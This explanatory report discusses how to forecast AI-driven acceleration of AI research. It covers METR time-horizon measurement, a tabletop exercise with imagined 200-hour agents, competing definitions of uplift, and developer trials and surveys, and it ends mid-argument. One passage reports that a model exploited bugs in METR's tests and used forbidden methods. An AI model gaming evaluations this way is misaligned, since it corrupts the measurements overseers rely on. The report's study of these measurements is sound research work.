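# Forecasting how AI agents would change the speed and organisation of AI research

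## What exactly is being forecast?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their artificial intelligence (AI) models through research. People think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code for it, run an experiment and keep the change if it helps. AI agents now do a growing part of this work. These are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI, so forecasters want to know how much faster the process could become and what people would still have to do. How much faster depends heavily on which kind of speed they mean, because a researcher may get ten times as much done while new models improve at almost the same rate as before.

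### From idea to result

A researcher at an AI company might suspect that a model would learn mathematics better if it trained on easy problems before hard ones. She first decides whether this question deserves her time more than the others on her list. Then she designs the experiment by choosing which models to train, how to order the problems, and which test of mathematical skill to use. Next she writes the code, launches the training runs on a cluster of specialised chips, and watches them for days in case one crashes. When the runs end, she analyses the scores, checks whether the difference could be due to chance, and writes up the result. Colleagues review it, and someone decides whether the change goes into the next large model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) in much the same way, except that it counts coding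 as part of designing the experiment.

By late 2026 agents did some of these steps well and others badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis, 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. In the imagined project, an agent could probably monitor the runs and would have a fair chance of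 producing the analysis, but the researcher could not count on it to start the runs correctly.

These rates describe only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegate. The rates also leave out the help an agent gives when it does half a task and a person finishes it.

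People still did most of the work at the two ends of a project, coming up with ideas and reviewing results. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and longest phase of a model's training, credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Infobae reports that some of them had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI systems have some skill in judging ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests), in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than finding one worth testing. When METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none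 of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Review has become harder in one respect. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasting the effect of better agents requires a measure of how much better they are. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs.

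METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's 50% horizon. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots success against task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

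The 80% horizon, the shorter length that the AI completes four times in five, comes from the same curve. In an analysis of the method by Alexander Barry, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For p = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter. If β were 3, success would collapse soon after the agent reached its limit, and the 80% horizon would be 63% of the 50% horizon. Real curves are much flatter. Thomas Kwa of METR, who in March 2026 ran an exercise in which colleagues pretended to have agents with a 200-hour horizon, assumed 50% success at 200 hours and 80% at 40. That corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent like this fails one time in five on tasks a fifth as long as its headline figure.

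The horizon is shorter still at higher success rates. Extending the same curve to 98% success gives tasks of a little over two hours, but this only illustrates the curve's shape, because METR's data cannot determine the curve at that end. METR (2026), a note also by Kwa on the limits of the measure, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because a single curve with two parameters is fitted to all the data. Yet Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% success or above, because errors are damaging or hard to spot.

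### What a 200-hour horizon would mean

The figure of "200 hours" measures the difficulty of a task. It doesn't mean that an agent would work unsupervised for five weeks, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

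METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of a company's code or history, so the recorded human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an employee who knows the project. A program can also check the results. Research often lacks clear instructions, a clean setting or an automatic check of success, and METR found that agents do worse on tasks that are messier in these ways. METR also estimates that agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen than for software tasks.

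Most projects that last months also involve other people, but no task in METR's collection requires the agent to go back and forth with a human. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job unaided. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work one can hand over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to repair.

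The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that on real work inside the companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam for ambiguous or impossible requests. These task lengths, or horizons, are 33 and 41 times shorter than he would expect from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's ability that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length, since a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's professionals take, as Naam acknowledges. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which seems a fair first guess at how much the messiness of real work shortens the horizons, though it rests on one writer's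 reading of company data.

### The values, and why they have become unreliable

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours, according to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. The 12-hour estimate was among the last within the range METR trusts. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam gives that model a horizon of four hours on the stricter 80% standard.

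Horizons are hard to measure partly because there are too few hard tasks. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to use in fitting the curve, and METR has only estimates of how long most of the longest tasks take humans. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how one scored the runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. It did this more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

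A 200-hour agent was therefore an extrapolation when Kwa proposed it in March 2026. He expected such agents in 12 to 18 months. Going from 12 hours to 200 takes about four doublings, so his forecast implies one every three to four and a half months. At the long-run rate given in his note, one every six or seven months, four doublings would take a little over two years.

### Four quantities, and a bakery

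Even a perfect measurement of agents would leave open what happens to research. Forecasts of "acceleration" can refer to any of four things:

- Labour uplift is how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI as without it, or as with an earlier AI. The figure means little until one names the comparison.
- Idea-to-implementation time runs from thinking of an idea to having a first working version to examine.
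- Project duration is the calendar time from the start of a project to its finished result, waiting included.
- The pace of AI progress is how fast the abilities of new AI models improve, whatever the cause.

Suppose a baker wants to improve her bread. For each new recipe she spends ten hours, spread over two days, weighing, mixing and shaping. The dough then needs a day to rise and bake, and her regular customers eat the bread for four weeks before she trusts their verdict. She has enough customers for one trial at a time. Now she buys a machine that cuts the ten hours to one.

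| | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work per recipe (labour uplift: tenfold) | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| From idea to first loaf (idea-to-implementation time) | 3 days | just over 1 day |
| From idea to verdict (project duration) | 31 days | just over 29 days |
| Recipes tested in a year (pace of progress) | about 12 | 12 or 13 |

If each trial teaches her as much as before, her bread improves about 7% faster. She might do better if she used her nine free hours to choose recipes more carefully, or gave up on a bad one after a week, and a second shop would let her run two trials at once. An AI company's equivalent of the second shop is more experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort,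 and more effort produces better models. In the baker's case, the machine supplied much more labour, but her customers limited how much that labour added to her total effort.

Figures from AI companies show the same spread. TechRadar reports that coding agents cut the time OpenAI's researchers needed to try out an experimental tool from several days to one. But in September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such measures of activity. Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts. METR regarded the polls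 as very weak evidence, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

### How people make the forecasts, and who uses them

Forecasters use four main methods. In a simulated exercise, or tabletop exercise, such as METR's simulated working days, people play roles in an imagined situation while a game master runs the session and decides whether their actions succeed. In surveys and interviews, researchers estimate how much more they get done with AI. Models of research output use equations to relate labour and experiment compute to progress. For example, an eight-parameter model in METR's *Notes* predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. A project timeline lists the steps of a project, how long each takes and which must wait for others.

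The first two methods apply mainly to labour uplift and idea-to-implementation time, timelines to project duration, and models of research output to the pace of progress. None has much of a track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the wider field of AI forecasting lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its methods.

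People have to make decisions anyway. METR wanted to plan its own work. Kwa feared that by late 2027 new models could appear so fast that METR could not stay informed without effective help from AI. METR also advises on individual models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. According to Chan and colleagues, companies must judge whether human reviewers can keep up with what agents produce and how much to invest in safety research and oversight. Governments have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

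These users need different numbers. A research manager deciding whether to hire cares about labour uplift, but a regulator would learn little from that figure about how soon the next dangerous ability might arrive. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to fix in advance the observations that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Only the companies are well placed to observe this, and they have competitive reasons to keep the figures private.

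## What happened when METR researchers pretended to have 200-hour agents?

In early 2026, three METR researchers spent two hours pretending to do their own jobs, with their real priorities, using AI agents that had a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best model available at the time had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Kwa, the game master, described this tabletop exercise in March in the note *We spent 2 hours working in the future*. He argued that METR had to invent new ways of working before it needed them. The game was meant to show how people would use such agents, what would hold them up and how much faster they would be. Most players thought they had done three to five times as much as they would have with the agents of February 2026.

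### The rules

In the game, only METR had 200-hour agents. The rest of the world stayed as it was in February 2026, so the players still tested that month's models with that year's version of Inspect, a software package for AI evaluations, and still waited for people to answer their email. This kept the office familiar but left out some effects of real 200-hour agents. AI companies would have them too and might release models faster, and outside reviewers could use them to reply sooner.

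Kwa gave the imaginary agents roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as early 2026 models, but made them more capable. They were excellent at tasks with checkable results and decent at messy ones. They worked twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 in its fast mode, and METR could afford to run them at that speed. Given the relevant background, they wrote as well as an entry-level METR employee. The players also had suitable versions of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and some basic methods for managing projects with them.

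The agents were assumed to succeed on 50% of tasks that would take a human 200 hours and 80% of tasks that would take 40 hours, provided the tasks were about as clean as the average task in HCAST, which METR uses to measure time horizons. For work that was harder to check, the game master decided how well the agent did.

One manager and two researchers played. They spent the first 15 minutes choosing goals, then played two simulated days of 35 minutes each, and spent the last 35 minutes discussing what had happened. Each day had two turns, and each turn began with a five-minute standup, a short meeting where a team compares plans. The players then had ten minutes to act out the morning in the first turn, or the afternoon and following night in the second. Each day ended with five minutes of observations. In total, the game included 40 minutes of simulated work.

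### A morning with Nate Rush

Nate Rush, one of the players, spent part of the first day prompting a future version of Claude to improve METR's systems for collecting data from people. Suppose one of his requests was for a tool that assigns test tasks to contractors and records how long each task takes.

After the standup, Rush opens a spreadsheet that all three players edit at once. For each simulated hour, he enters what he and his agents are doing. At nine o'clock he enters his request for the tool. He thinks a METR engineer would need 40 hours to build it and that ordinary software tests would show whether it works. The game master, who knows how long similar jobs have taken METR's staff, reads the entry and may ask Rush to explain it. If the game master agrees with both judgements, the agent has an 80% chance of success.

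In a hypothetical project that Kwa sketches in the same note, an agent spends three hours on building work that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. At that pace, Rush's tool would be ready by about half past ten. If it works, he spends the next hour learning what the agent built and then sends another request; otherwise, he has to find out what went wrong.

In the afternoon he needs a task for an agent to run overnight. The agent could do perhaps 200 human hours of work before morning, but only on a task that suited it very well, such as improving a clearly defined score. Such tasks would include making the tool's database faster, but not deciding what METR should ask its contractors to do.

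Rush's real second day went differently from his first. He was fully occupied just understanding what the other two players' agents had built.

### What the players noticed

Rush's trouble was typical. In this game and in two earlier trials with a single player, Kwa saw people try ideas without developing them first. An agent could start on an idea immediately, so a researcher who might once have thought for days could get a first version in a couple of hours and revise that. Researchers spent their time understanding the results when the task was well within the agent's abilities, and checking the work when it was near the limit of those abilities.

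Having agents to do the work also made it harder to choose which ideas to pursue. Agents could build the best three ideas at once, so there was little point in trying only one, but three parallel versions were harder to keep track of, even with AI-written summaries. People had to plan their days so that a long, well-defined job was ready by evening for agents to work on overnight. Work that agents could not speed up, such as collecting data from people, running experiments and waiting for comments, came to take up most of the schedule. In Kwa's hypothetical project, agents work for about eight hours out of 42 days.

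Tom Cunningham, another player, spent his time writing down what he wanted and commenting on the results, which he compared to running a laboratory. One sample request was for a table of benchmarks to help choose tests for outside risk assessments. A second agent would audit every claim in the table and mark it right or wrong. He might ask the agents he already had for a clickable graph, but in the game he expected that he could ask for a readable, verifiable report and leave the details to the agent.

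### Three to five times as much work

The players estimated a labour uplift of three to five times relative to working with the agents of February 2026, meaning one or two weeks' work in two days. The uplift over working without AI would be larger. For example, if February's agents had already doubled a researcher's output, the imaginary ones would have raised it to six to ten times its level without AI.

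The estimate is modest compared with what the agents could do. A single successful night could yield 200 human hours of work, or five working weeks, which is more than the players credited themselves with over both days. This is probably because few of their real priorities were jobs that agents could do overnight, and because understanding the output took up much of the day.

The estimate could still be too high. Kwa warns that optimism about how much the players would really have done may have skewed it, and that the figure would differ a good deal between teams. The game also ended after the second night, so nobody had to spend a third morning finding out what was wrong with that night's work. Kwa found the players' observations more interesting than the number, and he used only the lower end of the range when he later related uplift to time horizon.

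### From one guess to a formula

A horizon of 200 hours is about 17 times one of 12 hours. If that gives an uplift of three, and if uplift follows a power law, then

$$\text{uplift}=\left(\frac{H}{12\ \text{hours}}\right)^{k},\qquad k=\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 17}\approx 0.39$$

where H is the new horizon. Each doubling of the horizon would then let a researcher do about 1.3 times as much. Kwa gives only this version. With the players' upper estimate of five, k is ln 5 / ln 17, or 0.57, and each doubling multiplies output by about 1.5.

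The small difference between the two versions grows with the agents' time horizon. At 200 hours they are less than a factor of two apart. At 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, they give uplifts of about 7 and 18. At 20,000 hours they give about 18 and 68, so a forecast for such agents would vary almost fourfold depending on which end of a range guessed in one afternoon it started from.

Even with the right end chosen, nothing in the game indicates that uplift follows a power law. The formula has one adjustable number, k, and Kwa set it from a single estimate. The curve also passes through an uplift of one at 12 hours, but only because the comparison defines it that way. Many other curves fit equally well. Each doubling of the horizon might add about 0.49 to uplift instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. Or 29% of a researcher's time in February 2026 might have gone on things that no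 agent can shorten, while the rest shrinks in proportion as the horizon grows. Both of these curves also give an uplift of three at 17 times the horizon.

| Assumed relation | 200 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law through 5x (k = 0.57) | 5 | 18 | 68 |
| Power law through 3x (k = 0.39) | 3 | 7.3 | 18 |
| Same amount added per doubling, through 3x | 3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 29% of time cannot shrink, through 3x | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

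In the last line, agents a hundred times better than those in the game give the researcher almost no further benefit. The players' remarks about review and waiting make some levelling-off plausible, but they don't show where it would begin.

Applying the formula to an earlier model gives a reason to doubt it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, at four minutes. Twelve hours is 180 times as long, so with k at 0.39, a METR researcher in February 2026 should have been getting more than seven times as much done as with GPT-4. Unless GPT-4 slowed people down, the uplift over having no AI would have been at least as large. But according to METR's summary of a later note, Kwa argued in July 2026 that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, which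 is a much smaller uplift. The formula also fails for very short horizons, because it predicts that output approaches zero as the horizon does, and people did research before they had agents.

The 12-hour figure in the formula is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the imaginary agents had 38 times the horizon of the real ones, and an uplift of three implies a k of 0.30. If it was 66 hours, they had only three times the horizon, and the same uplift implies a k of about 1, meaning that uplift grows in proportion to the horizon. With an uplift of five, k ranges from 0.44 to 1.45 over the same interval.

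When Kwa posted his observations on an online forum, he put the exponent at 0.3 or 0.4 but said the game was too coarse to tell. Elsewhere, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he describes a better way to estimate uplift from horizons, by measuring how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of various lengths and AIs with various horizons. That would take screen recordings or detailed logs from code editors, whereas the game produced only a spreadsheet of what people imagined they would do.

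### Who decides whether messy work succeeds?

A reader on the forum objected that the rule letting the game master decide how well agents do on work that is hard to check was a major assumption that could change the conclusions. The reader had been letting Claude Opus carry out experiments with only high-level guidance, and often found on closer inspection that the model had made very poor choices that were not visible in the final output. By the time the experiment was good enough, the reader had lost much of the uplift. If longer and more complex tasks need proportionately more of this inspection, better agents might save much less time than the game suggests.

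Kwa's note addresses reliability. He expects that an agent's most valuable output would be evidence that its code does what the researcher specified, such as tests or a record of where it implemented each part of the design. The reader was not sure this would help. Tests can confirm that a program follows the design, but they are less useful for catching an experiment that compares the wrong two things.

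Another reader did not understand how anyone had decided what a 200-hour agent could do. Kwa replied that he had watched the spreadsheet constantly, asked players to explain their actions, and ruled on whether the AI would succeed. He estimated how many hours each action would take a human, based on how long METR's staff had spent on certain past tasks. The AI would succeed at a clean 200-hour task half the time or, on another reading of the rule, make about one big mistake on average.

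In an earlier version he had tried to treat messiness more formally. He gave each task a messiness score from 0 to 5, adjusted its length by the score, and rolled for success. As he wrote it, the effective length was the human time divided by 2 to the power of the score. He presumably meant to multiply, because dividing makes a messy task shorter and so easier for the agent. The table compares dividing and multiplying for a task that takes a person 40 hours, using the success curve that the game's two fixed rates imply.

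| Messiness score | Multiplying: effective length and chance of success | Dividing, as written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours, 80% | 40 hours, 80% |
| 1 | 80 hours, 69% | 20 hours, 88% |
| 3 | 320 hours, 40% | 5 hours, 96% |
| 5 | 1,280 hours, 17% | 1¼ hours, 99% |

Even with the formula the right way round, moving a task's messiness score from 0 to 3 halves the agent's chance of success, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much. Kwa dropped the scores partly because they were subjective. They were also too slow for a game in which three players each took at least 16 actions in 40 minutes of simulated work, or more than one action a minute between them. In the final version the players made a quick, intuitive judgement and checked it with him, so the people who estimated the uplift had also helped to decide how good the agents were.

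Kwa's reply explains how he ruled, and his knowledge of past METR projects makes his rulings better than pure guesswork. But the reply doesn't answer most of the first reader's objection. The rules specify how often an agent succeeds at clean tasks, but not how long a person needs to discover that it has failed. A game master can simply announce a failure, while in real work the researcher may find it a week later or never.

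Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap between clean and messy work was wide. In the same month as Kwa's note, METR reported that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. There was a similar gap in OpenAI's own research. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best model two months earlier, so GPT-5.2's was about six hours. An agent like that should succeed about half the time on clean tasks of four to eight hours, but in March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 13% of the company's research tasks of that length. Some of the difference may again be because specialists work faster than METR's professionals.

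The players' own work was also poorly suited to agents. METR designs evaluations, and when it later asked models to do this, its staff found none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to the article, is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. More capable agents may overcome this, but the rules specified agents with the uneven abilities of early 2026. Such an agent might reach 200 hours on clean tasks and still design evaluations poorly.

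According to Kwa, players spent their time understanding results when a task was easy for the agents and checking the work when it was hard. A stricter game master, who rated messy tasks as harder, would have changed the numerical result and also shifted players' time from understanding results to checking work. Players might then have finished the game worrying less about which of three ideas to pursue and more about whether any of them had worked.

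### No second game, but a first measurement

Two players rated the game 9 out of 10 and the third gave it 11. Kwa hoped to run it about once a month with different teams and suggested variants, including one with 50-hour agents. METR's list of research notes included no later run as of late November 2026. The estimate of three to five still comes from a single afternoon of play, though METR may have run the game again privately.

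METR has since measured something close to what the players were guessing. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model that set the game's baseline, or Anthropic's later model Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

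This compares a better AI with Opus 4.6, as the players' estimate does, but it comes from people who did the work. The task suited agents, though, because making a script faster is a well-defined goal of the sort the players would have left agents to work on overnight, and nobody had to wait for a colleague's comments. The gain could be smaller on messier work.

If Kwa's formula holds, a speed-up of 1.8 would mean Fable 5 has a horizon of about 55 hours, or about 34 hours with the steeper exponent. Measuring that horizon reliably would therefore be a first, rough test of the formula, though well short of the 200 hours Kwa devised it for.

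## How much faster does a single researcher become, and can researchers tell?

Everyone in METR's pilot study had to speed up the same script, which made the two groups easy to compare. In ordinary work, people choose their tasks, and they choose differently once an agent makes some tasks easier. A researcher who used to make do with a spreadsheet may now build an interactive web page for every experiment. She gets more done, but how much more depends on whether the measure is the tasks she used to do, the tasks she does now, or the value of her work.

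### Three answers for one working day

METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) gives each of these its own measure:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do the tasks of a typical pre-AI day if she had AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks of a typical day now would take her without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times as much value she produces with AI, choosing her tasks freely in both cases.

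In one of METR's examples, an agent makes code changes five times faster but doesn't speed up work on documents. Suppose a researcher splits a ten-hour day evenly between the two. Without the agent, a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five, so she finishes five documents and one code change. With the agent, a code change takes one hour. She still splits her day evenly, so she finishes five of each.

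The agent would let her do the old day's work in six hours instead of ten, so her uplift on old tasks is 10/6, or 1.67. Without the agent, the new day's work would take 5 + 25 = 30 hours instead of ten, so her uplift on new tasks is 30/10, or 3. To measure uplift in value, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root, so that neither is worth much without the other. Her day's value rises from √5, or 2.24, to √25, or 5, so her uplift in value is 5/2.24, or 2.24.

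The three measures come further apart as the agent gets faster at coding:

| Coding becomes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 times faster | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 8 times faster | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 23 times faster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12 |

Value always lies between the other two. With the agent, she could do 1.67 times as much of her old mix of work in ten hours, so if she switches to another mix, it must be worth at least 1.67 times as much as her old output. Without the agent, she had time for a third of the new mix, but chose to produce five documents and one code change instead. That work must have been worth at least a third as much as what she produces now, so the value of her work has at most tripled.

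This reasoning assumes that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, that she knows how much the agent helps, and that she picks her tasks to produce the most value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR agreed that they had simplified but replied that their main point holds under broader assumptions. METR also gives reasons why the order might fail in practice. For example, people act on the speed-up they think they get, which may differ from the real one, and they may use an agent now because they expect to get better at it.

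Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app would once have taken him months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

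Even a small share of such tasks can inflate the estimated speedup for a whole week. Suppose an academic spends 4 of her 40 hours on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI helps with nothing else. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she could truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast. The players in METR's exercise also thought in terms of working time when they estimated a speedup of three to five times, so their figure is probably closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value.

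### Timing developers

METR's 2025 trial used AI tools that are now long out of date, but it is still the best-known reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who picked tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*, 2025). METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Because the developers made their estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, METR could check whether tasks overran by more when it allowed AI.

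Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, according to a study abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

METR later repeated the trial with newer tools. It estimated that AI cut task time by about 18% for some of the original developers, according to Navigara, a company blog. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, so a small slowdown is still possible.

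The bigger problem was which developers and tasks the study included. METR (2026) found that a growing share of developers would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the developers who expected most from AI and the tasks on which it would help most, and both omissions lower the estimated speedup. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may have changed who applied. METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. If a developer finishes three tasks in an hour that way, it is unclear whether each took an hour or 20 minutes.

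Even without these problems, the two results would be hard to compare. Cunningham (2025) pointed out that most participants in the first trial had not been using AI, whereas those in later studies would be. People who are used to agents put different tasks on their to-do lists. The first trial therefore measured something close to uplift on the tasks people chose before they used AI, and its successor measured something between that and uplift on the tasks they choose once they are used to agents. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster reflects both better tools and different tasks.

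METR decided to change the design. One remedy is to give everyone the same tasks, as in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, so that developers can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a new set of about 50 tasks every few months, at roughly $10,000 for each model tested. However, the choice of tasks largely determines the result, because some suit agents much better than others.

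### Reading the transcripts

Another method does not require a comparison group working without AI. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), she estimates that in January 2026 AI cut the time seven staff members needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The factor may be higher for people who run more agents at once.

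Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give an agent. If AI makes someone ten times faster on tasks that now fill a fifth of her week and doesn't speed up the rest, she is 2.8 times as fast over the whole week. Even that figure counts every Cadillac task at the time it would have taken by hand. Epoch AI has language models judge how long engineers would have needed to write AI-assisted code themselves, and it makes the same point about these estimates, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

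### Asking 349 people

In a survey between February and April 2026, METR (2026) tried to get people to think about value. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How many months would they have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of themselves, without AI, would their team have to hire to replace them?
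- What fraction of the value would they have produced without AI?

The median answers imply an uplift in value of 1.4 to 2. When METR asked about speed, the median answer was 3. This gap fits the theory, though METR had expected a larger one. METR asked one of the value questions about other years as well, and the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

Most people's answers were moderately consistent with one another, and METR removed only ten respondents for contradictions and other anomalies. But the answers to two of the questions did not match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that she would have produced half the value in one month. METR had also expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, because several people cannot share one person's job without some loss. The number of copies was not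 clearly higher, which suggests that many respondents were giving a general impression of how much AI helps.

METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of ten or more. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. It was suspicious of two more and lacked the information to judge another two. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, and METR suspected that even this person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value.

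METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected their estimates in light of the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual opinions of it.

Developers in the 2025 study believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If METR's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their estimates of 1.4 to 2 would fall to 0.9 to 1.3. This correction is probably too large, since the tools have improved and Kwa attributes part of the earlier error to inexperience with AI. But no later study has compared people's estimates of their own speed with measured times as directly.

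### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a serial uplift above two from coding agents alone. A serial uplift of two is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

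He starts with four assumptions:

- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI.
- A line of code is worth as much as it was then.
- AI helps only with code.
- Researchers divide their time so as to produce the most value.

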